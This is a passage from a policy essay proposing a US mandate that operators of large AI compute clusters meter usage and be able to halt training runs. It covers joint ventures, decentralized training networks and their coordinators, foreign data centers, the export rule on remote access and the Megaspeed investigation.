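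The developer could still feed the monitor false readings, since it controls the machines that produce them. The monitor should therefore compare the readings with the site's electricity use. If the developer reported 20,000 idle H100s in a hall drawing 29 megawatts, the monitor would know that something was wrong.

An intruder who took control of an outside switch could shut down a developer's public services along with its training. Requiring two of the monitor's employees to act together would reduce that risk. The agency should also choose the monitor and pay it from a levy on developers, because a developer that hired its own monitor could replace a strict one. The cost should be manageable, since even $10 million a year, which is a guess, would equal about four hours of Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter of 2026.

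Chip suppliers could hold the switch instead, but they ordinarily have no control over chips they have sold. They could withhold spare parts and software updates, but a run might finish before the cluster needed either. Relying on suppliers would also fail at Google, the largest owner of AI compute. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, so the supplier would be the developer's own parent company.

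Suppliers would be more useful for finding clusters, because an agency with their delivery records could do much better than outsiders working from published accounts. The agency would still miss smuggled chips, and resale would make some owners harder to trace.

The best combination is a duty on every operator above the floor, delivery reports from chip vendors, and a monitor for the few companies able to complete a frontier run alone. The monitor requirement could start at 300 million TPP, or about 19,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 8-bit operations in 77 days. The clause might read:

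> If a covered provider assigns accelerators with a total processing performance of 300 million or more to its own staff or to companies under common control, it shall give an independent monitor that the agency selects a live copy of its usage readings and the means to disconnect those accelerators. This duty does not apply to accelerators that an unaffiliated covered provider can already meter and disconnect.

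Abilene would not need a monitor, because Oracle can disconnect the machines there. Meta and SpaceX would need one for clusters they keep for themselves. Tesla would need one too, even if it trained only self-driving software, because its machines could be repurposed within days.

### Regulating the developer instead

If the provider and the developer are the same company, Congress could skip the provider clause and regulate the developer directly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for this approach, with regulation triggered by a company's characteristics, such as its annual spending on AI research or compute, rather than by the size of a particular model's training run. The paper estimates that five to ten US firms develop frontier systems.

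Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They also doubt that regulators can define training computation clearly. They ask whether it should include work repeated after a failure, the computation used to generate artificial training data, or learning that continues after release. Developers would have an incentive to choose whichever answers kept them below the threshold.

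These objections are less damaging to a floor based on installed accelerators, which counts every chip regardless of what it is doing. Their broader point is harder to answer, because some of the risk comes from how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. No usage meter would detect lapses in either, so only duties on the developer can address them.

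Existing rules for AI developers don't accomplish what the mandate would. ARI (2026) reports that three states have laws on frontier safety frameworks and that the Trump administration regularly blocks model releases under criteria it has not specified. Blocking a release doesn't stop the training that comes before it, and a developer can use a powerful model internally without releasing it.

Regulating only developers also requires knowing who they are. A company renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour would spend about $350 million a year. If the law applied only above $1 billion, an illustrative figure, the company could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 73 days without having any duties under it. A company above the threshold might not declare itself. In either case the cloud provider would see a very large customer, which is why Heim and colleagues call providers a "first line of detection".

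That reply is weakest for self-owned clusters, where there is no provider to notice anything. The agency would have to rely on inspections, chip vendors' delivery records and landlords' reports of power use. It could learn from these that a large cluster existed, but not what the developer was training on it, so it would still need authority to question the developer.

Congress should therefore impose both kinds of duty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) similarly combines data center usage reports with risk assessments and advance approval for developers. A developer law can set the safety rules, and the capability mandate helps the agency find companies that ignore them and stop their training.

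### Government and university clusters

Public bodies have some good reasons to seek an exemption. The federal government doesn't need a private company to tell it what its own machines are doing, and usage records from a military cluster could expose classified work. A civilian agency's power to halt a military system could also interfere with the chain of command.

An exemption for everything at a government site would be easy to misuse. Private contractors run most US national laboratories. A developer could form a research partnership with a laboratory, train a commercial model on its exempt machines and take the model away afterward. It could also donate a cluster to a public agency while keeping the right to most of its computing time.

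The exemption should therefore cover the government's own work rather than its buildings or machines. It should end when a private party can use the cluster for its own purposes or keep the trained model. Military and intelligence clusters should still have the metering and halting tools, because public ownership does not make a dangerous model safer. Their records could stay within the classified system and be checked by an inspector general outside the project's chain of command. A separate statute could specify who may order a halt.

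Universities need less special treatment because the floor would exclude the typical campus cluster. Renting 1,900 H100s would cost $33 million a year, which few research groups could afford. This exclusion should relieve much of the fear that led universities to challenge the FCC's broadband order.

A university with a cluster above the floor should have the same duties as any other operator. Otherwise, a company could fund a campus cluster in return for most of its computing time, or a professor's start-up could train models there and call it research. Grants could pay for the tools the mandate requires without giving developers a place to avoid them.

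### Subsidiaries and joint ventures

A developer would gain nothing by moving a cluster into a wholly owned subsidiary, because the draft definition counts companies under common control together. The subsidiary also couldn't serve as the "unaffiliated" provider that makes a monitor unnecessary.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a harder case. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture and Meta owns 20%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The venture's budget of about $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and connectivity. Meta says it will lease all of the facilities once construction finishes. The initial term is four years, according to TelecomTV's *Meta Announces Joint Venture with Funds Managed by Blue Owl Capital*.

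A clause covering whoever owns the data center would bind the joint venture, which may have no engineers who can stop a job. Defining the provider by administrative control would cover Meta instead, assuming Meta runs the machines there as it does elsewhere.

A developer could find a weak point by using several small ventures. Suppose it set up five with different investors, each owning and running 1,500 H100s, and held too small a stake to control any of them. Each would fall below the floor, but together their 7,500 chips could perform almost half of a 10^26 run in 90 days. If the developer took 89-day leases, the exception for short rentals would keep it outside the mandate too. Congress could add:

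> Companies that each administer accelerators with a total processing performance of 12 million or more are under common control if one person, together with its affiliates, is entitled to more than half of each company's accelerator time in any month.

All five ventures would then have to build the tools. The 12 million minimum would exempt a very small cloud company with one large customer.

The statute also needs to define "unaffiliated", because a venture can be formally independent of the developer and still depend on it. At Hyperion, Meta holds only a fifth of the joint venture's shares but manages the property. If the venture had a duty to cut the power in an emergency, Meta's own staff might have to do it. A company should count as unaffiliated only if the developer owns less than a quarter of it and doesn't manage the site or supply the staff who would carry out an order.

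## Decentralized networks and training spread over many sites

The draft definition works when a company controls a large block of accelerators. A decentralized network may have no such company, because most owners who pool their machines in it fall far below the proposed floor of 1,900 H100s.

Slow connections used to rule out training a large model on a decentralized network. Chips normally update one another several times a second during training, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data center, according to Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms*. Newer training methods work over these slower links by having the chips communicate far less.

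### How training works over slow links

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Its ideas come from federated learning, in which consumer devices train a shared model without handing over their data, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026). One round has four steps:

1. Every worker, which may be one server or a whole data center, starts with the same copy of the model, θ.
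2. Each worker m trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others, and ends up with θₘ.
3. Each worker calculates the difference Δₘ = θ − θₘ, which records how its training changed the model.
4. The workers average their differences and use the average to update the shared model, which everyone then copies for the next round.

DiLoCo exchanges updates once every H training steps instead of after every step, which cuts the traffic of ordinary training by a factor of H. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's inventors used values of H up to 500 with only a small loss of performance.

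Compressing the updates saves much more. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet, exchanging updates every 30 steps. Each participant sent only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096, using 14 bits for each value and its position. It kept the rest and added it to later updates, so little information was permanently lost.

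A full update for this model, at 32 bits per parameter, would be 288 gigabytes, and the compressed one was about 2. Over 30 steps, each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes instead of 8,640, a roughly 4,400-fold reduction. On a connection of one gigabit per second, uploading a full update would take 38 minutes after every 40 seconds of computing, while uploading the compressed update would take 16 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing.

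Decentralized training produces a somewhat worse model for the same amount of computation. Epoch AI calculates that going from one worker to eight worsens the model as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computation to match one in a data center.

DiLoCo also requires every worker to hold the whole model, which excludes home computers from large runs. Pluralis Research instead splits the model into stages and gives each machine one stage. The machines pass compressed intermediate results from stage to stage, so an ordinary gaming GPU can take part and no participant has the complete model.

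### One company with several large sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes hyperscalers that link their own clusters from communities that train models over the internet. The distinction matters for a coverage clause because a hyperscaler's clusters still have one operator.

Google DeepMind tested a version of DiLoCo suited to such a company in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). It divided a training run among eight groups of chips. Each group sent pieces of the model to a central synchronizer, which did not wait for slow or broken groups. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8% on text tests, against 70.1% for ordinary training, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The results held for models of up to 9 billion parameters, still small by frontier standards.

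Power supply is the main reason to spread a frontier training run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. OpenAI's lease of a 10-gigawatt campus fits that forecast.

The mandate would cover this company without new wording, because it counts all of an operator's accelerators together. The halting tool needs more care, because disconnecting a single site would only slow a run in DeepMind's system, where the other groups keep training when one drops out. The operator should have to show that it can stop a job at every site at once. Its tools should also cover the synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors and would not appear in an inventory of accelerators.

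A developer could also rent its sites from several unrelated operators. Ansari notes that software for recognizing AI training becomes less accurate when a job is spread over several providers. The loss of quality would make such a run more expensive, though. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would need nine operators, each just under the floor. With Epoch AI's figure for the loss, it would need about 15.

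### The largest public runs

Several companies have trained models over the internet and published the results. Prime Intellect accepted only approved participants for INTELLECT-1, as did Nous Research for Consilience, which ran on its Psyche network. Covenant AI let anyone with suitable machines join Covenant-72B, and Pluralis Research did the same for Pluralis-8B (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Macrocosmos ran Orion-100B on machines it had rented for the purpose (Cruz, *Orion-100B*).

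The table's estimates of total computation use the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, the unit of text a model processes.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total operations | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at once, with 112 H100s | 82% of time spent computing |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only | – |
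| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 in all, 17 in an average round | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of a data center's |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 GPUs in five data centers | About 65% of a data center's speed |

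The efficiency figures are not comparable. Covenant-72B's 94.5% means its machines rarely sat idle waiting for data, but it doesn't account for the quality lost by exchanging updates less often. Orion-100B has the most parameters, but it was a test of the system and did not produce a finished model. Macrocosmos stopped it after two days to save money, and it used about a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's computation.

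Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the five. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers.

Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent, so training "over the internet" did not mean training on home computers. The connections were probably fast too. Lidin and colleagues give an upload limit of 110 megabits per second, but they may have meant megabytes. They report that the whole exchange took 70 seconds, and a 2-gigabyte update would take more than two minutes at 110 megabits per second.

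All these runs are far smaller than frontier training. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the biggest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the computation used in decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

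The runs in the table suggest that growth slowed in 2026. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computation as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B used much less. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 210 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. The gap between Covenant-72B and most of the 2026 Claude models is smaller, but only because those models took less computation to train.

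### Reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Pretraining over the internet is hard because every machine's work changes the same model. In reinforcement learning, most machines can generate practice attempts separately, using copies of the model that are a few steps out of date. They send back the attempts as text, which requires transferring little data. A smaller group scores the attempts and updates the model.

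Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped train a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, so companies won't necessarily spread this work over many sites just because it is easy to do so.

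For a coverage clause, the ratio of outside compute to the developer's own matters more than the number of machines. A developer with 1,500 H100s of its own would be below the coverage floor, but it could direct another 6,000 H100s' worth of work on other people's machines. It would still be easy to identify, because the machines that update the model can stay in one place under its control.

### Who could carry the duty

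A typical participant in Covenant-72B had the equivalent of about 18 H100s, a hundredth of the proposed floor. The 17 participants in an average round had about 4.9 million TPP between them, below the 12 million at which an operator would have to register. The draft definition would therefore cover nobody in the network. That is reasonable for a run of this size, but it would be a serious omission if a network grew a hundredfold while each participant stayed small.

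US financial regulators have faced a similar problem with cryptocurrency services that claim to have no owner. In 2019 guidance, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) distinguished people who supply software from people who use it to transmit money for others. Suppliers are not money transmitters, but the owner or operator of a decentralized application can be. The compute mandate could cover five kinds of participant in a training network, and FinCEN's distinction helps classify most of them.

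A developer who publishes a training program is the weakest candidate for coverage. The developer cannot see or stop the people who run it, and FinCEN's approach would not cover someone in that position. The developer could build in a halting function, but if the code is public, users can remove it.

A foundation that issues tokens controls the participants' reward but not their machines, so it can't meter or halt a training run. If it can withhold payment, many participants will leave, but slowly, and those with other reasons to take part will stay. If the blockchain issues tokens automatically, the foundation may not be able to withhold anything. Its payment records could still help investigators, which is a reason to require it to keep them.

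Each machine owner can unplug a machine but can do little about the run as a whole. Pluralis-8B continued through 607 departures because its software sent the work to other machines. Each owner also held only one stage of the model and could not have measured the total computation. An order to stop the run would have to reach hundreds of people, many of them abroad. Owners above the floor would be covered anyway, as would large clouds that rent machines to participants. A cloud could disconnect those machines if someone told it which accounts were using them.

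The coordinator of the run is a much better candidate. Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster in their system, but acknowledge that Pluralis-8B "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". A Pluralis service controlled which machines could join and assigned each to a stage. Only Pluralis machines averaged the participants' work, and Pluralis stored the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed. The company also recorded how much computation each machine contributed, so it could have metered the run. If it had shut down its own machines, the participants' copies would have diverged and the run would soon have failed.

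Covenant-72B had a similar point of control. A program called a validator scored each participant's update and chose at most 20 for each round, and it could have rejected them all. But the coordinator couldn't have met a duty to identify participants, because the run took place on the Bittensor blockchain, which recorded only identification numbers that could change hands. For the same reason, Lidin and colleagues can say only that "at least" 70 took part.

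The developer who starts the job chooses the model, the data and the length of the run. The developer is often also the coordinator, as Covenant AI was. When the two are separate, the developer belongs under a law for AI developers, because it may be unable to stop a network that somebody else runs. The coordinator should still have to identify the developer, since the developer is the closest thing to a customer.

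The duty has to follow the role, since a network can outlast the company that started it. Covenant AI left the project after finishing its model, and the part of the Bittensor network that had trained it took a new name and planned a run with a trillion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). A rule that named Covenant AI would have become useless within weeks. Congress could add to the definition of administrative control:

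> A person that decides which accelerators may join a training run, or which accelerators' results the run accepts, has administrative control of those accelerators for that run, even if other people own and operate them. Publishing software, issuing tokens or recording transactions does not by itself give a person administrative control.

With this wording, the coordinator of a network like Covenant-72B would have to register once it had 42 participants with eight B200s each, and build the full tools at 105 participants. To halt training, the coordinator would refuse new updates, stop admitting machines and stop distributing the model. Participants could still copy the latest version and start again under a new coordinator, as a developer can start again after a landlord cuts its power.

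Under FinCEN's guidance, the rules don't apply to a company that holds only one of several keys to a customer's wallet, because the company lacks total independent control of the money. That test would be a bad model for training networks, where almost everyone has partial control, because it would exempt the coordinator too.

### Networks that nobody coordinates

The coordinator clause fails if there is no coordinator. Avraham and colleagues say their goal is a protocol that works without central orchestration. Other research reduces the technical need for a coordinator. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact averaging of every worker's update with approximate mixing, which keeps the copies of the model close but not identical. In its experiments, the method's results were comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched them, and it handled communication failures better.

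Courts have had mixed success with cryptocurrency services of this kind. The founders of one trading service transferred control to Ooki DAO, an organization of token holders, and told its members that this would protect the service from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the organization itself. After nobody appeared to defend it, a federal court ordered it in 2023 to pay about $640,000 and shut down its website. A compute regulator could win a similar judgment and still find no one able to build a metering tool.

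In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash programs that nobody could alter or control, because they were not anyone's property. The case concerned a different statute, but a capability mandate faces the same practical difficulty, since someone has to carry it out. CALEA never solved this problem for peer-to-peer calling. For a network with no coordinator, the government would have to rely on the laws for developers and on covered cloud providers that host many of the machines.

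### How large the gap is likely to become

Epoch AI thinks decentralized developers are unlikely to assemble frontier amounts of compute this decade, although it considers such training technically feasible. The largest AI companies can afford data centers, which are more efficient, so they have little reason to train over the internet. For everyone else, the main obstacle is money. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 900 participants like Covenant-72B's, and renting the machines would cost roughly $97 million. That estimate assumes no loss of quality. Under the pattern Epoch AI describes, a network of that size would need almost four times as much computation to reach the same quality.

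Pluralis Research, which has a commercial interest in decentralized training, argues that no core technical obstacle to it remains. Past projects show that large networks can form when people have a reason to join. At its peak, the volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, according to Epoch AI. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Bitcoin's own machines can't train models, so the comparison shows only how much investment a token can attract.

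Better training methods would also let a decentralized network train more capable models even if it never grew. In about three years, a run using as much compute as Covenant-72B could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations if training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, or in about five years if it improved threefold a year. This matters little for a mandate aimed at frontier training, because frontier models will have advanced by then.

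The gap is therefore too small for now to justify lowering the floor for everyone. The draft treaty's floor of 16 H100-equivalents would cover each of Covenant-72B's participants, but few small operators could afford to comply. Adding the coordinator clause would impose almost no burden while the networks are small. The agency should also measure the largest decentralized runs in its annual review. It can begin without new reporting powers because Pluralis Research publishes a live dashboard and Bittensor records participation on a public blockchain.

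## Compute located or sold outside the country

A developer can move its training abroad without using a decentralized network. It can rent a whole data center in Malaysia, send its code and data over the internet, and download the finished model a few weeks later. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, as the Supreme Court repeated in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). The draft definition of a covered provider doesn't mention territory, so a court would probably limit it to machines inside the country.

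### What connects a government to a foreign data center

A government can claim authority over a cluster because of where the machines are, who operates them, who owns the operator, who uses them, or where the chips came from. The table applies these five grounds to six hypothetical clusters, with the United States as the government claiming authority.

| Cluster | Machines in the US | US operator | Operator's parent in the US | US customer | Chips made with US technology |
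|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cloud company in Virginia, French developer | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| US cloud company's branch in Malaysia, French developer | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| US cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary, French developer | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singaporean cloud company in Malaysia, US developer | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gulf developer's own cluster of Nvidia chips | No | No | No | No | Yes |
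| Chinese developer's own cluster of wholly Chinese chips | No | No | No | No | No |

A government has the most practical power over data centers in its own territory, because its inspectors can enter the building and its courts can penalize the staff. It can also regulate data centers abroad through the operator's nationality. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, makes providers under US jurisdiction hand over customer data they control, even if the servers are in another country. But a cloud company can put each foreign data center in a local subsidiary, which is legally a foreign company. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on customer identification exempted such subsidiaries. A mandate could instead apply to parent companies headquartered in the country and require them to make their foreign subsidiaries comply.

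A rule that binds customers works even when U.S. law cannot reach the operator. Congress could forbid American developers to train large models on machines that nobody can meter or halt, wherever the machines are.

The origin of the chips is the broadest basis for covering compute abroad. US export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's, which are made mainly in Taiwan. The Commerce Department relied on this link to American technology in its interim final rule of November 19, 2026.

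### When renting a chip was not exporting it

For years, American export rules restricted the sale of a chip but not its rental. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Commerce Department thought of an export as something that moved, such as hardware or downloaded code, so letting foreigners use software on an American server without giving them a copy was not an export. Commerce's 2009 opinion on cloud computing treated rented processing power the same way.

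The distinction mattered little until October 2022, when Commerce began restricting shipments of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that could not import the chips could still rent them in a third country. Commerce now describes the new rule as a "logical extension" of its controls on shipments.

The rule requires a license to supply chips to a data center that will rent them to certain customers, but it does not classify renting out compute as an export. According to Morrison Foerster, it also contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies, so the legality of some past rentals may be in dispute.

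The Commerce Department issued the rule but did not write it. A press release from its Bureau of Industry and Security credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This unusual arrangement strengthens the case for letting other agencies petition for coverage under a compute mandate.

### How section 744.24 works

Suppose a dealer wants to sell 5,000 H100s to a data center in Portugal that plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese company. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires the dealer to get a license if it has "knowledge" of the plan. The 1,000 chips exceed the rule's threshold for significant compute, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

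The rule covers the subsidiary despite its Dutch address, because it applies to any customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes mainland China and Hong Kong. The rule would still apply if the subsidiary bought the compute through a Spanish reseller, because it covers "direct or indirect access". It also covers compute supplied "to or for" such a company, which seems to include compute supplied to a contractor that trains a model on the company's behalf.

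The rule applies to data centers "wherever located", but it does so by controlling exports and later transfers of chips abroad. It appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents a cluster in Virginia, because the cluster's chips never leave the United States, though a domestic capability mandate would cover the cluster's operator.

As in Commerce's 2024 proposal, a company can count as knowing something if it is aware that it is highly probable or willfully avoids the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including whether people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them. But a dealer that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies may have no knowledge at the time of the sale.

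The rule partly makes up for this by covering later changes of use. If the Portuguese data center rents its chips to a local bank and two years later reassigns 1,000 of them to the Dutch subsidiary, the data center's owner or operator must get a license, even if it took no part in the original export. Export law can treat a new use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chip has not moved.

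"Commercial recommender systems", which choose what online shoppers and social media users see, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. That is a better reason to exempt the work than the machines, because a cluster that ranks videos in March may be able to train a language model in April. The data center would have to watch for that change in use.

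Data centers that already served the restricted customers have until about February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a license. If they keep serving those customers without one, they "face future export restrictions". A company that plans to keep buying American chips will take this threat seriously, but it may not deter a company that already has all the chips it needs. During those 90 days, a data center with 100,000 H100s could complete about three runs of 10^26 operations, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chips' rated speed. Comments on the rule are due by January 19, 2027, so Commerce may still revise these terms.

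Another part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because Commerce sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from those countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Singaporean competitor there would need one.

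### A license requirement, not a capability mandate

Section 744.24 is a license requirement aimed at certain foreign customers. It does not require any data center to install a meter or build a way to halt one customer's job. If the Portuguese data center rented all 5,000 chips to a French or American developer, the section would not apply, however dangerous the model. A violation could bring penalties, but Commerce might have no way to stop the training.

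Three features of its scope are still worth copying. A test based on the ultimate parent prevents a company from avoiding coverage through a foreign subsidiary. The words "direct or indirect" cover chains of resellers, and the provision on later changes of use covers clusters that were harmless when they opened.

The knowledge standard and the recommender exemption would be mistakes in a capability mandate, because operators must build the tools before anyone knows which customers or jobs they will host.

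Commerce could turn the license into a kind of mandate by approving a shipment only if the foreign operator agreed to build metering and halting tools and to let inspectors test them. This would reach companies that no American statute could easily bind directly, such as the Gulf developer in the table. But it would apply only to chips that needed a license, and the main penalty would again be the loss of future supplies.

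### What is known about Megaspeed

The rule appeared during a scandal over Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based data center company that was once part of a Chinese gaming business and took its present name in 2023. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Bloomberg also called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If we guess that an H100 and its share of a server cost $40,000, that sum would buy about 115,000 H100s, or 60 times the proposed floor.

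In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that they are investigating and that Commerce opened an inquiry into possible export violations in 2024. In June 2025, Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

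On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. American suppliers now need a license to sell them anything covered by the export regulations, and Commerce will review applications with a presumption of denial. Liang notes that listed companies may also struggle to get spare parts.

The central allegation, that restricted chips went to China, remains unproved. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that Commerce based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any had occurred. It also found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. The company says it cooperated with the US inspections and has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The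 United States and Singapore are still investigating, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is too.

Alibaba's role shows why it matters whether chips were shipped or rented. Alibaba owns one of the listed companies, Singapore's Apex Enterprise Solutions, which had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes billion-dollar prepayments linked to renting AI computing. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Proof that Alibaba rented chips in Malaysia would not show that any had gone to China. According to Wiley Rein, export controls generally did not cover such rentals before November 19. Under the new rule, Apex would count as a Chinese customer because its parent is Chinese.

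The scandal probably sped up the rule or at least made it easier to issue, since Commerce released the rule on the day of the joint statement. But Wiley Rein calls the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal is unlikely to be its only cause.

A compute mandate could not have prevented smuggling, but it might have made the facts easier to establish. An operator of Megaspeed's apparent size would have had to report its capacity every year, and inspectors could have compared the reports with Nvidia's deliveries. American agents would still have needed Singapore's help to enter the premises.

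### The two bills in Congress

Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let Commerce control remote use of a restricted item as it controls exports. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026. Neither appears to have become law by early December.

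The November rule has made new legislation less urgent but not redundant. The rule depends on treating the chips as exported or transferred, whereas a statute could regulate remote use directly. Direct regulation by statute would be easier to defend in court now that judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. It could probably also cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. Congress would still have to separately require providers to build metering and halting tools, because authority to restrict remote access would not create that duty.

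### Would training move abroad?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 75% of the AI computing capacity in its dataset was in the United States and about 15% was in China as of March 2025. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, so these shares are rough.

An American mandate would reach more compute if it were based on ownership rather than location. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI owned about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All seven are headquartered in the United States. A definition based on the operator's parent company would cover most of that capacity, whatever country it was in.

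The remaining 22% was equivalent to about 4.4 million H100s, and a frontier training run might need only 20,000. Many of those chips are in small installations or in China, but Megaspeed's reported imports suggest that a little-known company can acquire a very large number of chips within three years. A developer looking for a foreign supplier that the mandate doesn't cover could probably find one.

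Training is also easier to move than most industries because it doesn't have to be near its users and the finished model can be sent across a border in hours. OpenAI announced plans in 2025 for a 1-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. A mandate limited to data centers in the United States would not cover that campus, but one that applied to any operator with an American parent company would cover it if Oracle or OpenAI controlled the machines.

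The leading American developers would find it much harder to move their headquarters abroad than their training. Their staff, investors and largest customers are mostly in the United States, and a developer that moved its headquarters might need licenses for chips it can now obtain without them. A legal duty on American customers would therefore remove most of the benefit of renting from an uncovered supplier. The duty would not apply to foreign developers, but they have no American training to relocate.

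Extraterritorial duties also have drawbacks. Building the tools would be the smallest, because a hyperscaler could use much the same software in Malaysia as in Virginia. Losing foreign customers may be a larger one. A French hospital or ministry might not want to depend on computing that an American official can order halted, and it could turn to a local provider outside the mandate. A halt order could also require an operator to break its contract or the law of the country where it works.

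The Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier rule of this kind, amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster. The new rule is narrower, but the Bureau of Industry and Security says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

The mandate should apply to American companies' operations abroad, because the risk that companies will move compute overseas to avoid it outweighs the modest cost of building the same tools there. The power to halt jobs should be more limited. When a foreign customer's job runs abroad, the operator should need the host government's consent before obeying an American order to halt it, unless a treaty provides otherwise.

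### The case for coordinated rules

Unlike Washington, a host government can inspect a building without asking another country's police, bind local companies that have no American parent, and order a halt under its own law. Singapore seems willing to help with enforcement. Bot Mutiny reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he did not want the country to be "used and abused as a conduit" around American export controls.

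Coordination could begin with a few countries. If the United States and China host about 90% of known capacity, agreements with a few other large hosts would cover much of the rest. Their laws could use the same size threshold and count the compute of affiliates in other countries. Otherwise a company could stay below every national threshold by keeping 1,500 H100s in each of five countries. The laws should also take effect together, for the same reason that the FCC gave every broadband provider one deadline.

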